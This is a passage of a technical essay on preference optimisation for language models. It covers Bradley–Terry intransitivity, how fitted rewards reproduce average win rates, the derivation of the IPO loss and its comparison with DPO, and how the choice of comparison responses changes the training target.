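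This is good evidence that the model is close to right but not exact. The same calculation gives 33% for the three-response example, so the example is much more extreme than the Arena data. The example also shows that preferences can have a cyclic part without a majority cycle. The largest estimated excess was on coding prompts, where judging takes more effort. However, Xing cautions that pooling votes from many people and prompts can itself produce a cyclic part, and that the platform chose which models to compare.

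The Arena figure is also about whole models, whereas a reward model has to score individual responses. Models' average performance over thousands of prompts may be easy to put on one scale even if individual responses are not.

Singh and Davidov (2026), in *Testing for lack of fit in paired comparison data*, develop more sensitive tests and report substantial, previously unnoticed intransitivity in real datasets. They remark that researchers rarely check the assumption. *A Likelihood-Ratio Test for Verifying Weak Stochastic Transitivity* (2026) explains that the usual tests presume transitivity and look for evidence against it, so a small dataset will tend to pass even if the underlying preferences are intransitive. The paper's test instead accepts transitivity only when the data support it.

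There is more evidence on language models as judges, because it is easy to ask them about every pair. Xu, Ruis and colleagues (*Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, 2025) studied AlpacaEval, a benchmark in which a model picks the better of two responses to an instruction. They chose four sets of three models and showed the judge each pair of responses in both orders to reduce the effect of position. With GPT-4-Turbo as the judge, preferences were intransitive on 4% to 8% of instructions, and the rate was highest for three models of similar strength. With GPT-3.5-Turbo, the rates were 21% to 23%. Three independent coin flips would produce a cycle 25% of the time, so GPT-3.5-Turbo did only slightly better than chance on this measure.

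Xu and colleagues found no majority cycles among 20 models when they averaged GPT-4-Turbo's preferences over all instructions, although the sizes of those preferences still departed from the Bradley–Terry pattern. Averaging over prompts can hide intransitivity in individual comparisons, which is a reason for caution about taking reassurance from the Arena result.

Another study of model judges, *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability* (2026), had them compare eight systems' summaries of each of 30 documents. Across judges, between 0.8% and 4.1% of triples violated transitivity, but for one judge and criterion, two-thirds of the documents contained at least one violation. The paper takes this as a sign that averages hide unreliable documents. But that share could also arise if all the documents were equally reliable. Eight summaries form 56 triples, so if each triple had an independent 2% chance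 of violating transitivity, about two-thirds of documents would contain at least one violation.

Stronger models seem to be more consistent. *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) measured 20 models' own preferences and found that cycles became rarer as capability rose, with a correlation of −0.67 in choices involving questions from Quora. Some of the cycles came from models that favour options in a particular position. Among the 14 models without a strong position bias, the correlation was −0.60, and a rank correlation was weaker and no longer statistically significant. The models in the AlpacaEval study are also several generations old, so I would not use its rates to describe current judges.

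Developers may also remove intransitivity before training. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), which describes a family of reward models, treats the Bradley–Terry model as a smooth approximation to noisy, partly intransitive preferences. Its pipeline corrects or down-weights labels that create cycles and conflict with a reward model checked against human-verified data. This is reasonable when the cycles come from careless labels, but it erases real disagreement when they come from groups of people who want different things, as in the example with three judges.

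### What the fitted reward reproduces

Now suppose that the Bradley–Terry model is wrong and a developer fits it anyway. Assume unlimited data, pairs of responses drawn independently from μ, and a reward model flexible enough to give each response any score. Fitting then maximises

L(r) = Σ_y Σ_y′ μ(y) μ(y′) P(y ≻ y′) log σ( r(y) − r(y′) ).

Consider a small increase in the reward of one response, z. The derivative of log σ(t) is 1 − σ(t), so pairs that z wins push its reward up, by an amount proportional to P(z ≻ y′) [1 − σ(r(z) − r(y′))]. Pairs that z loses push it down, in proportion to [1 − P(z ≻ y′)] σ(r(z) − r(y′)). Subtracting one from the other, the products of P and σ cancel and leave

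∂L/∂r(z) = μ(z) Σ_y′ μ(y′) [ P(z ≻ y′) − σ( r(z) − r(y′) ) ].

At the best fit this derivative is zero for every response. Munos and colleagues conclude that, for every z that μ can produce,

Σ_y′ μ(y′) σ( r(z) − r(y′) ) = P(z ≻ μ).

The left side is the average win probability that the fitted model predicts for z, and the right side is the true average. The model gets each response's average right even if its predictions for every pair are wrong.

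The left side depends on z only through r(z) and increases with r(z), so a response with a higher average win probability must have a higher reward. The fitted rewards therefore rank responses by P(y ≻ μ), as the win-rate target does.

When μ is uniform, the average win probability is the Borda score, named after a voting rule. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) prove this case in *Distributional Preference Learning*. Their theorem also holds with a penalty on large rewards, which guarantees a finite solution even when some response wins every comparison.

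Fitting the three-response example under a uniform μ gives rewards of about 0.89 for A, 1.33 for B and 0 for C.

| Comparison | True probability | Fitted probability |
|---|---|---|
| A beats B | 0.55 | 0.39 |
| A beats C | 0.55 | 0.71 |
| B beats C | 0.95 | 0.79 |

The fitted model predicts that B beats A 61% of the time, but B actually wins 45% of the time. The prediction for every pair is off by 16 percentage points, and the errors cancel in each response's average win rate. For example, A's predicted win rate is 16 points too low against B and 16 points too high against C. In the cycle of the three judges, every response has an average win rate of exactly one half, so all three get the same reward and the fitted model predicts a 50% win rate in every comparison.

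Siththaranjan and colleagues construct a similar example of what can go wrong. Response a has a value of 10 for 60% of people and 0 for the rest. Response b has a value of 3 for 90% of people and 1 for the rest, and response c has a value of 2 for everyone. A majority prefers a to b, and a also has the highest average value, at 6 compared with 2.8 for b and 2 for c. But b beats c 90% of the time, while a beats each of the others only 60% of the time, so the fitted reward is highest for b. A developer who cares about majorities and one who cares about average benefit would both object to this result.

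Siththaranjan and colleagues ran an experiment with real data from Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset, whose judges had conflicting instructions. Some were told to pick the more helpful response and others the less harmful one. The researchers trained reward models on each part of the data and on both, then tested them on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a model into a harmful answer. The reward model trained on helpfulness scored the harmful answer above a safe one in 52% of cases, the one trained on harmlessness in 4%, and the one trained on both in 25%.

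A single averaged score hides the disagreement between the two groups of judges. The proposed alternative predicts a range of possible scores for each response and ranks responses by the low end of that range. In one version, this cut how often the harmful answer ranked higher from 25% to 13%, but lowered accuracy at judging helpfulness by two percentage points. The gain depended on ranking by the low end, since the same model ranked the harmful answer higher in 32% of cases when it used the average score.

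### The nearest Bradley–Terry model

The condition on averages also has a geometric interpretation. Pukdee and colleagues show that the Bradley–Terry loss equals a constant plus an average, over pairs, of the KL divergence from the true preference to the fitted one, with each pair weighted by how often it occurs in the data. (Each preference is a probability distribution over which of the two options wins.) Fitting therefore picks the Bradley–Terry model nearest to the truth as measured by this average, which gives the most weight to the pairs that judges saw most often.

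In the three-response example, the remaining divergence averages 0.10 bits per comparison when all pairs are equally common. Xing reports 0.0034 bits for the best fit to the Arena votes, and some of that is sampling noise.

More data does not remove this error. Pukdee and colleagues tested this with two sets of artificial preferences, one that followed the Bradley–Terry model and one altered to violate it while keeping the same nearest Bradley–Terry model. As the training data grew from 128 to 131,072 pairs, the learned reward approached the same target in both cases. The average error in predicted preference probabilities fell from 6.9 to 2.8 percentage points in the first case, but only from 10.2 to 6.6 in the second. A developer who saw only that the reward was converging could not tell which kind of preferences it had been trained on.

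### Why the reward depends on the data

If the Bradley–Terry model is true, the developer's choice of pairs doesn't affect the learned reward, as long as the pairs cover all the responses and there are enough of them. The true reward fits every pair perfectly, so it is the best fit under any μ. Munos and colleagues prove that the choice does matter whenever the model is wrong. They take a pair, y and y′, whose fitted probability is wrong, and make y′ more common in μ. Under the old μ, the error on this pair cancelled against errors on other pairs, so y's average was right. With more weight on y′, the errors no longer cancel. The old reward therefore no longer satisfies the condition on averages, and fitting must produce a different reward.

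In the three-response example, suppose that C makes up only a tenth of the draws from μ, and that A and B split the rest equally. The fitted rewards become about 1.11 for A, 1.09 for B and 0 for C. A now ranks first, although the judges' preferences have not changed.

In principle, a model that takes both responses as input and directly estimates P(y ≻ y′) avoids the problem. Munos and colleagues point out that it learns each pair's probability separately, so common pairs do not distort its estimates for rare ones. With limited data, it will still be less accurate on rare pairs.

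The ordering result assumes that pairs are drawn independently from a single μ. If different responses face different opponents, the best fit still reproduces each response's overall share of wins, but a response may have a high share only because its opponents were weak. The fitted reward partly adjusts for opponent strength, as a chess rating does, so it can rank responses differently from their raw shares.

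In *Bradley-Terry Training Can Distort Outcome Probabilities of Initially Accurate Language World Models*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to predict what happens when a simulated robot pushes a cube. They then trained it further on comparisons in which a truthful judge picked whichever of two predicted outcomes was closer to what had happened. Ties did not count, and μ was far from uniform because the compared outcomes came mostly from the model's own predictions. The order of the best-fitting scores differed from the Borda order in 107 of 153 situations.

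The main finding is that the model's predictions were accurate before the extra training, but afterwards it put 33 to 43 percentage points of probability on outcomes that never occurred in the situation at hand. An outcome that never happens can still win comparisons by being close to what did happen. Chat is very different from this robot task, but there too a fitted score measures success in comparisons, and it is a mistake to read it as anything else.

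### The same order with different spacing

The win-rate and fitted-reward targets both tilt the reference policy exponentially by a function f(y). For the win-rate target, f(y) = P(y ≻ μ). For the fitted-reward target, which DPO shares, f(y) = r(y). If the training pairs are independent draws from the same μ that defines the win rate, both choices of f rank responses in the same order. The same response therefore has the largest increase in probability relative to the reference policy under both targets, and the same response has the largest decrease. In the three-response example with a uniform μ, both targets favour B, so replacing the reward with a win rate does not by itself put the Condorcet winner A first.

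The win-rate and fitted-reward targets rank A, B and C in the same order but space them differently. With τ = 1 and a uniform reference policy, the win-rate target gives them probabilities of 0.34, 0.38 and 0.28, while the fitted-reward target gives them 0.34, 0.52 and 0.14.

Much of this difference comes from the units. For a small gap t, σ(t) is close to 1/2 + t/4, so a gap in reward is about four times the corresponding gap in average win probability. In the three-response example, the factor is about 4.4 both between B and A and between A and C, so multiplying τ by 4.4 for the fitted-reward target would make the two policies almost identical.

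However, no single adjustment works for every prompt. Take two prompts with two responses each, and a uniform μ. On the first prompt, people prefer one response 60% of the time, so the gap in average win probability is 0.10 and the gap in reward is 0.41, about 4 times as large. On the second, they prefer one response 99% of the time, and the gaps are 0.49 and 4.60, a factor of more than 9. With the same τ for both prompts, the fitted-reward target therefore favours the preferred response relatively more strongly where people already agree. The gap in average win probability is always below 1, but the gap in reward has no upper limit, which is the source of the over-fitting that critics attribute to DPO.

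## Transforming preference probabilities: win rates against log-odds

The charge of over-fitting comes from Azar and colleagues, who trace it to Ψ, the function that their general objective applies to each preference probability before averaging over μ. The number attached to a response is

f(y) = Σ_y′ μ(y′) Ψ( P(y ≻ y′) ),

and the optimal policy follows from it as before. They call this family of objectives ΨPO, short for Ψ-preference optimisation. A strictly increasing Ψ has the same role as h in Zhang and Ranganath's theorem, so their two premises allow all such choices equally.

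If Ψ leaves the probability alone, the solution is the win-rate target. If Ψ(q) = log(q/(1 − q)), it is the log-odds target.

### When log-odds lead back to reward

Suppose the Bradley–Terry model holds. The log-odds that y beats y′ are then r(y) − r(y′), and their average over μ is

f(y) = Σ_y′ μ(y′) [ r(y) − r(y′) ] = r(y) − Σ_y′ μ(y′) r(y′).

The last term is the same for every y, so it does not affect the optimal policy. The log-odds target is therefore the policy that maximises expected reward minus the KL penalty, which is also the target of RLHF and DPO. This policy does not depend on the comparison distribution μ, whereas the win-rate target does, even in this case. For example, if the comparison responses beat both y and y′ almost every time, y and y′ have nearly equal average win probabilities, although their rewards may be far apart.

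When the Bradley–Terry model fails, the three targets come apart. In the three-response example, with τ = 1 and with μ and the reference policy both uniform, they give these probabilities:

| Target | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win-rate | 0.34 | 0.38 | 0.28 |
| Fitted-reward | 0.34 | 0.52 | 0.14 |
| Log-odds | 0.29 | 0.63 | 0.09 |

The log-odds target favours B most strongly because B beats C 95% of the time. A 95% win rate has log-odds of 2.94, almost fifteen times that of a 55% win rate. The win rates themselves exceed one half by 0.45 and 0.05, a ratio of nine.

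When both responses in each pair are drawn independently from μ, average log-odds are also the rewards whose differences best fit the pairwise log-odds by least squares. The Bradley–Terry loss fits probabilities instead, which limits how much any one pair can affect the rewards.

### Certain preferences

If every judge prefers y to y′, the log-odds are infinite. The log-odds target then gives y′ a probability of zero, whatever the value of τ.

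Suppose, for example, that there are only two responses, people prefer the better one with probability P, and μ and the reference policy are both uniform. The responses' average win probabilities differ by P − 1/2, so the win-rate target gives the better response probability σ((P − 1/2)/τ). Their average log-odds differ by log(P/(1 − P)), so the log-odds target gives the better response probability σ(log(P/(1 − P))/τ).

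| P | Win-rate, τ = 1 | Log-odds, τ = 1 | Win-rate, τ = 10 | Log-odds, τ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.52 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.51 |
| 0.99 | 0.62 | 0.99 | 0.51 | 0.61 |
| 0.999999 | 0.62 | 0.999999 | 0.51 | 0.80 |
| 1 | 0.62 | 1 | 0.51 | 1 |

Under the log-odds target at τ = 1, the policy produces the better response with probability P, the rate at which people prefer it. At τ = 10, the penalty keeps the policy near one half for moderate preferences, but its effect weakens as P approaches 1 and disappears at P = 1. Under the win-rate target, P = 1 gives the probability σ(0.5/τ) derived earlier, which is still near one half at τ = 10.

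Average win probabilities lie between 0 and 1, so when Ψ is the identity, one response's log-ratio to the reference policy, log(π(y)/π_ref(y)), can exceed another's by at most 1/τ. Any bounded Ψ gives a similar limit, and the identity is the simplest such choice.

Truly unanimous preferences may be rare, but small samples often make preferences look unanimous. If 80% of people prefer y to y′, three judges will all choose y about half the time. With only one label per pair, the observed preference is always 0 or 1.

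Azar and colleagues conclude that DPO over-fits whenever observed preferences are certain. Their argument assumes the Bradley–Terry model. Without that assumption, the fitted-reward target can stay finite when the log-odds target is infinite. Suppose that y always beats y′, but y′ sometimes beats z and z sometimes beats y. A very large reward gap between y and y′ would make at least one of those other wins almost impossible under the fitted model, which would make the fitting loss very large. The best-fitting rewards therefore stay finite, while the average log-odds of y are infinite. Fitted rewards go to infinity only when some response, or group of responses, never loses to anything outside it.

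Language-model data usually meets this condition. A long response rarely appears in more than one labelled pair, so a typical pair contains one response that has only won and one that has only lost. DPO's loss on such a pair keeps falling as the policy widens the gap between the two responses, and no finite gap minimises it.

Two-stage RLHF starts from the same labels, but Azar and colleagues think its separate reward model protects it from overfitting. Developers regularise that model, so it underfits and gives moderate rewards where the best-fitting rewards would be infinite. DPO has no separate reward model and so loses this regularisation, as Calandriello and colleagues also point out. Stopping training early can partly replace it.

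### Deriving the IPO loss

Identity preference optimisation (IPO) aims at the win-rate target and, like DPO, trains on labelled pairs with no reward model. For a policy π, write

s(y) = log( π(y)/π_ref(y) ).

Under the win-rate target, the normalising constant cancels between any two responses, which leaves

s(y) − s(y′) = [ P(y ≻ μ) − P(y′ ≻ μ) ] / τ.

There is one such equation for every pair of responses. Together they fix all the ratios between the policy's probabilities, so only the win-rate target satisfies them all. Azar and colleagues turn the system into a single loss by squaring the errors and averaging over independent draws of y and y′ from μ:

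L(π) = E[ ( s(y) − s(y′) − [ P(y ≻ μ) − P(y′ ≻ μ) ]/τ )² ].

The loss is zero at the target. It is a convex quadratic in the policy's logits (unnormalised log-probabilities), and it is flat only in the direction that adds the same constant to every logit. That shift does not change the policy, so the target is the only minimum, local or global.

A developer cannot compute this loss, because the average win probabilities are unknown. A labelled pair supplies only I(y, y′), which is 1 if the judge chose y and 0 if the judge chose y′. Azar and colleagues put the label in place of the difference:

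E[ ( s(y) − s(y′) − I(y, y′)/τ )² ].

The substitution works only over all pairs together, so it looks wrong for any particular pair. In the three-response example, the label for A against B averages 0.55, whereas the difference between their average win probabilities is −0.10.

To see why, expand both squares. The terms in (s(y) − s(y′))² are identical, and the terms without s do not affect which policy is best. Only the cross-terms remain. With labels, the cross-term contains

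E[ s(y) I(y, y′) ] − E[ s(y′) I(y, y′) ].

For a fixed y, the label averages P(y ≻ μ) over the draws of y′. For a fixed y′, it averages 1 − P(y′ ≻ μ) over the draws of y. Because y and y′ have the same distribution, one can rename y′ as y in the second expectation, and the expression becomes

E[ s(y) ( 2P(y ≻ μ) − 1 ) ].

With the true differences in place of labels, the cross-term contains

E[ (s(y) − s(y′)) (P(y ≻ μ) − P(y′ ≻ μ)) ] = 2E[ s(y) P(y ≻ μ) ] − 2E[ s(y) ] E[ P(y ≻ μ) ].

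Average win probabilities have a mean of one half under μ, so this is the same expression. The two losses differ by a constant that does not depend on the policy. The proof assumes that both responses are drawn independently from the same μ, so it does not cover a dataset that pairs a strong model's answers with a weak model's.

The last step uses each label twice. If y_w beat y_l, then I is 1 for the pair in that order and 0 in the reverse order. Let g = s(y_w) − s(y_l). The average of the two squared errors is

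½ [ (g − 1/τ)² + g² ] = ( g − 1/(2τ) )² + 1/(4τ²).

Dropping the constant gives the IPO loss, the average over labelled pairs of

( log( π(y_w)/π_ref(y_w) ) − log( π(y_l)/π_ref(y_l) ) − 1/(2τ) )².

IPO thus regresses the gap between two log-ratios to the fixed number 1/(2τ), which is 5 at τ = 0.1. If the gap is already 8, IPO's loss pulls it back down, while DPO's loss would still push it up.

The policy still reflects the strength of each preference, despite the fixed number. Suppose 80% of labels favour one of two responses. Those labels pull the gap towards 1/(2τ), and the other 20% pull it towards −1/(2τ). The best compromise is the weighted mean, 0.3/τ, which matches the win-rate target's (P − 1/2)/τ.

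The solution is unique only if μ and π_ref give positive probability to the same responses. Azar and colleagues give an example in which three responses are equally likely under the reference policy, but μ never draws the third. The loss then fixes only the ratio between the probabilities of the first two. If people always prefer the first to the second and τ = 1, that ratio is about 1.65. A policy with probabilities 0.62, 0.38 and 0 satisfies this, but so does one that gives the third response a probability of 0.9 and divides the remaining 0.1 in the same ratio.

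### DPO and IPO on three responses

Azar and colleagues tested the DPO and IPO losses on three responses, y_a, y_b and y_c, with one adjustable number per response. They trained for 18,000 steps at several values of τ and repeated each run ten times. In one dataset, y_a beat y_b, y_b beat y_c and y_a beat y_c, once each. DPO moved all its probability to y_a at every τ they tried, while IPO stayed near the reference policy when τ was large.

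IPO cannot set all three gaps in this dataset to 1/(2τ), because the gap between y_a and y_c must be the sum of the other two. Its least-squares solution puts y_a ahead of y_b, and y_b ahead of y_c, by 1/(3τ) each. With a uniform reference policy and τ = 1, the probabilities of y_a, y_b and y_c are 0.45, 0.32 and 0.23. At τ = 0.1, the probability of y_a is 0.96.

If y_c had beaten y_a instead, the three labels would have formed a cycle. Each response would then have one win and one defeat, and both loss functions would leave the reference policy unchanged at any τ.

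Azar and colleagues also test a response, y_c, that never wins. They report that DPO drives its probability to zero at every τ, while IPO lowers it by an amount that depends on τ. They consider this the more common problem in real data, since a response that appears once has an even chance of never having won. However, the dataset printed in the paper contains only two comparisons, both between y_a and y_b, with one win each, which gives no reason to change y_c's probability under either loss. The reported behaviour follows if y_c has also lost once to y_b. DPO then sends y_c's probability to zero, while IPO makes y_c e^(−1/(2τ)) times as likely as y_b, or about 0.61 times at τ = 1, again with a uniform reference policy.

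These experiments confirm the algebra, as they were almost certain to do. They cannot show how often the problem matters in a language model, which learns about one response from many similar ones.

### The example with four responses

Azar and colleagues also compared the methods on the four responses described earlier, three of which form a cycle. These are the full preferences, with both kinds of average under a uniform μ:

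| Response | Against y₁ | Against y₂ | Against y₃ | Against y₄ | Average win probability | Average log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| y₁ | 0.50 | 0.99 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.4975 | 0.60 |
| y₂ | 0.01 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.3775 | −1.15 |
| y₃ | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.4375 | −0.27 |
| y₄ | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.6875 | 0.82 |

Both averages favour y₄, but the log-odds ranking is fragile. If y₁ beat y₂ with probability 0.999 instead of 0.99, y₁'s average log-odds would rise to 1.18 and y₁ would come first. y₁ takes the lead once the odds of that win pass 243 to 1, a probability of about 0.996. The change from 0.99 to 0.999 raises y₁'s average win probability by less than 0.003, and y₄ keeps a wide lead on that average.

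So under the log-odds target, the choice between y₁ and y₄ can depend on whether one judge in a hundred or one in a thousand prefers y₂ to y₁. That difference is too small to measure with most datasets, and a developer would learn nothing from it about how y₁ compares with y₄.

With uniformly drawn pairs, DPO's ideal loss gives rewards that rank responses by average win probability. The fitted rewards are about 1.11 for y₄, 0.26 for y₁, 0 for y₃ and −0.26 for y₂. At τ = 0.1 and with a uniform reference policy, DPO's target policy therefore generates y₄ more than 99.9% of the time. The paper says DPO picks y₁ at this τ because the 0.99 skews the result in y₁'s favour, which cannot be the reason under these conditions. A comparison distribution dominated by y₂ could put y₁ first, and so could unfinished training. The paper's explanation describes the log-odds target, though even with that target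 0.99 is not quite high enough to put y₁ first.

### When rewards are right but the choice of policy is limited

Reward and win probability can disagree even when preferences are not cyclic. Zhang and Ranganath prove that under the Bradley–Terry model, every strictly increasing Ψ gives the same best policy when there is no penalty and any policy is allowed, because the response with the highest reward is the most likely to win against any opponent. Munos and colleagues show that reward and win probability can favour different policies when only some policies are allowed.

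Their example has three responses, y₁, y₂ and y₃, with rewards 0, log 9 and log 2, which fit the preferences exactly. y₂ beats y₁ 90% of the time and y₃ about 82% of the time, and y₃ beats y₁ two-thirds of the time. Without constraints, the best choice is y₂ on either criterion. Now suppose a policy must write y₁ exactly twice as often as y₂. The main candidates are a policy that writes y₁ two-thirds of the time and y₂ one-third of the time, and a policy that always writes y₃.

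The mixture has an expected reward of (log 9)/3, or about 0.73, compared with log 2, or about 0.69, for y₃. Yet y₃ wins when the two policies meet:

(2/3)(2/3) + (1/3)(2/11) = 50/99.

The mixture gets its high expected reward from the large advantage of y₂. In a pairwise comparison, that advantage can at most make y₂ win every time, and the mixture produces y₂ only a third of the time. The mixture therefore loses narrowly, with its opponent winning 50.5% of comparisons, so the two objectives differ even when one number per response describes the preferences perfectly.

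Nobody would impose that exact constraint on a language model, but Munos and colleagues suggest that a KL penalty can have a similar effect, for instance if the policy first sets the probability of y₃ and a strong penalty then limits changes to the balance between the other two. A neural network also cannot represent every possible policy. So even if the Bradley–Terry model is true, a developer who wants to win comparisons has a reason to maximise win probability directly, though one who trusts the reward as a measure of benefit has an equally good reason to prefer the mixture.

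### Objections to IPO

The uniqueness theorem requires much more data than anyone has. Jiang, Huang and Wei (2024), in *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling*, object that IPO and DPO both constrain only the ratio between the probabilities of the two responses in a labelled pair. Multiplying both probabilities by the same number changes neither loss. With few constraints, which they consider almost always the case, many policies minimise the loss, some of them far from the reference policy. They propose dropping the implicit penalty and training the model to keep giving high probability to the examples used to train the reference policy.

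Training starts at the reference policy, which partly answers the objection. If each response had its own adjustable logit, gradient descent would never change the logits of responses outside the dataset. But a language model uses the same parameters for all its responses, so training on one pair can change the probability of text that no judge has seen. The objection therefore still applies to the claim that IPO always keeps the policy close to π_ref. IPO provides a weaker guarantee by limiting how far the two responses in a labelled pair can move apart.

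Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* that the KL penalty is too weak when the data cover few of the possible responses, so even full control over the KL divergence might not be enough. With rewards between 0 and R, the penalty lets a policy raise a response's probability by a factor of up to about e^(R/τ). Average win probabilities lie between 0 and 1, so the argument applies to the win-rate target, with R = 1, whenever a developer has to estimate these probabilities.

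Their example has a safe response that the reference policy produces half the time, and two rare responses that it produces with probability 1/(2n) each. The safe response has reward 1/2, one rare response has reward 1, and every other response, including the second rare one, has reward 0. With n labelled pairs, there is a fair chance that neither rare response appears, so the learner cannot tell from the data which one is good. If it guesses wrong, then with n = 100 and τ = 0.1 the KL-penalised policy produces the bad response about 60% of the time, up from 0.5% under the reference policy.

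Huang and colleagues add a χ² penalty, which grows with the probability ratio instead of its logarithm. In the same case, with both penalties at strength 0.1, the bad response gets about 3%. Their method changes one line of DPO, and they prove that, under the Bradley–Terry model, it competes with any policy the data cover well. The example is a worst case, because the learner considers only two possible reward functions and breaks a tie badly. It still shows that replacing log-odds with probabilities protects against extreme policies caused by infinite f, but not those caused by wrong f.

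Other critics complain that IPO stays too close to the reference policy. When the IPO loss for a pair is zero,

log( π(y_w)/π(y_l) ) = log( π_ref(y_w)/π_ref(y_l) ) + 1/(2τ).

*Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) concludes that the policy can still assign the loser a higher probability than the winner. At τ = 0.1, IPO multiplies the winner's probability relative to the loser's by e⁵, or about 148. If the reference policy makes the loser a thousand times more likely than the winner, the loser remains more likely after perfect training. *Explicit Preference Optimization* (2025) similarly objects that, for any finite target gap, the result depends on the reference policy.

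Any KL-penalised target behaves this way, so the objection is to using a penalty at all. A wrongly ordered pair also doesn't necessarily mean the policy is bad. Two long responses can both have tiny probabilities, in which case their order has little effect on what users see. Zhang and Ranganath reject ranking accuracy as an evaluation because it ignores how often the policy generates each response.

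Their own criticism is more troubling because it concerns the whole of training rather than its end point. They show that a lower DPO loss need not mean a higher win rate, and extend the argument to IPO and other losses on fixed data. Apart from a constant, the ideal IPO loss is twice the variance, under μ, of log(π/π*), where π* is the win-rate target. The penalised win rate falls short of its maximum by τ KL(π ‖ π*), which is τ times the mean of log(π/π*) under π. The variance and the shortfall are both zero at the target, but elsewhere the variance weights responses by their probability under μ, while the shortfall weights them by their probability under π.

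IPO loss and KL divergence from the target can rank policies very differently. Suppose that μ and the target both produce two good responses almost half the time each and a bad one once in a thousand. One policy splits the good responses 62 to 38, while a second produces the bad response half the time and splits the rest equally between the good ones. The second policy is about a hundred times further from the target in KL divergence, but it has the lower IPO loss because μ so rarely draws the bad response.

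Zhang and Ranganath recommend choosing among saved versions of a model by measured win rate instead of loss. That is sensible advice for DPO as well, so the objection gives no reason to prefer either DPO or IPO. It does weaken the case for IPO as a direct way to maximise win rate.

### Comparisons on language models

If certain preferences made DPO fail badly in practice, IPO should do clearly better on real models. So far it has not.

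Zhang and Ranganath compared the objectives directly, using reinforcement learning instead of the IPO and DPO losses. They tuned Pythia-2.8b, a small open model, on two datasets with four penalty strengths and three ways of estimating preferences. A separate judge model supplied the labels and measured win rates against the starting model. They found that no choice of Ψ (identity, logarithm or log-odds) was systematically best. How well a run had minimised its training loss predicted its final win rate better than the choice of Ψ did.

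In their results, which transformation does better seems to depend on the source of preferences, although many of the differences are small. When training used the judge's own probabilities, the identity beat log-odds in seven of eight settings. With a learned Bradley–Terry reward, log-odds won six of eight. This would fit Azar and colleagues' concern, since raw log-odds from a confident judge can be extreme. But training with the learned reward also had a less noisy signal, because it did not need to compare each response with a random one from the starting model. The experiment cannot separate these two explanations.

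Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2025), in *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur*, tuned each loss more thoroughly than most comparisons do. They tried at least six penalty settings and four learning rates per method, mainly on Llama models with 3 and 8 billion parameters, and measured win rates on standard instruction-following benchmarks. After this tuning, every method did about as well as DPO or worse. Performance depended most on whether a loss compares the winner with the loser or scores each separately. DPO and IPO both compare the two, which suggests they should perform alike.

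In *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, Li (2026) trained Qwen 2.5 models on pairs built from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and tested them on new problems from the same set.

| Model size | IPO accuracy | DPO accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion parameters | 34.5% | 34.0% |
| 1.5 billion | 52.2% | 49.1% |
| 7 billion | 81.4% | 83.9% |

At 1.5 billion parameters, Li also ran DPO and 19 variants, including IPO, five times each. No variant beat DPO by a statistically significant margin after correction for the number of tests. Li estimates that the choice of loss makes a difference of about one percentage point, compared with about fifty for model size.

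These figures are weak evidence about the targets. Accuracy in mathematics is not a win rate, and Li set τ to 0.1 throughout, although the same τ gives a different penalty strength in each loss. Gorbatovski and colleagues avoided that problem by tuning, but tuning may also hide the weakness IPO was designed to remove. A developer who picks the best penalty, learning rate and number of passes through the data can stop DPO before its gaps grow very large. IPO's main remaining practical advantage would then be that it needs less careful tuning, which none of these comparisons measured directly.

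IPO's other advantage is that its target needs no Bradley–Terry model, which makes it a useful starting point for theory. Wei, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Efficient Direct Primal-Dual Optimization for Constrained Preference Learning*, use it where judges compare both which response is better and which is more costly or harmful. Their objective maximises the probability of winning on quality while limiting the probability of being judged more costly. They prove bounds on how far the trained policy can fall short of the best one and how far it can exceed the limit, without assuming that a reward or cost score exists. Online versions of IPO draw the comparison responses from the policy as it trains, so μ is no longer fixed.

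## How the choice of comparison responses changes the target

The comparison distribution μ is part of the objective, so two developers who use the same judges, reference policy and τ can still aim at different policies if they use different choices of μ. In practice, though, μ is often just the model that happened to generate the data.

### When A overtakes B

In the three-response example, A beats each of B and C 55% of the time, and B beats C 95% of the time. Write μ_A, μ_B and μ_C for the three responses' shares of μ. The difference between the average win probabilities of A and B is

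P(A ≻ μ) − P(B ≻ μ) = 0.05 μ_A + 0.05 μ_B − 0.40 μ_C = 0.05 − 0.45 μ_C,

where the last step uses the fact that the shares add to one. The difference is zero when μ_C = 1/9. If C's share is smaller than that, A comes first, and if it is larger, B does. The split of the remainder between A and B makes no difference to which of them leads.

The table shows the effect on the win-rate target when τ = 0.1, the reference policy is uniform, and A and B have equal shares of what remains after C's share.

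| C's share of μ | P(A ≻ μ) | P(B ≻ μ) | π*(A) | π*(B) | π*(C) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/20 | 0.526 | 0.499 | 0.55 | 0.41 | 0.04 |
| 1/9 | 0.528 | 0.528 | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.04 |
| 1/3 | 0.533 | 0.633 | 0.26 | 0.71 | 0.04 |
| 2/3 | 0.542 | 0.792 | 0.07 | 0.90 | 0.02 |

C itself is never a serious contender, but its frequency decides which of the other two wins.

This matters when μ is a pool of candidate answers that all count equally. Suppose a pool of ten has five versions of A, four of B and one C, and judges treat all versions of a response alike. C's share is 1/10, so A leads B by 0.005. Adding one near-copy of C raises the share of C-like answers to 2/11, and B then leads A by 0.032, even though the judges' preferences are unchanged and a majority still prefers A to B.

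Suppose C is B with a spelling mistake. The more often a model makes this mistake, the more comparisons B wins easily, so the mistake favours B over an unrelated answer, A. Removing duplicates from the pool would help, but somebody has to decide which answers count as duplicates, and two answers with quite different wording can lose to B for the same reason.

### Training pairs, opponents and baselines

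Comparison responses serve as part of the labelled pairs in training, as the opponent in the objective, and as the baseline in the final evaluation. They can come from a different model in each role.

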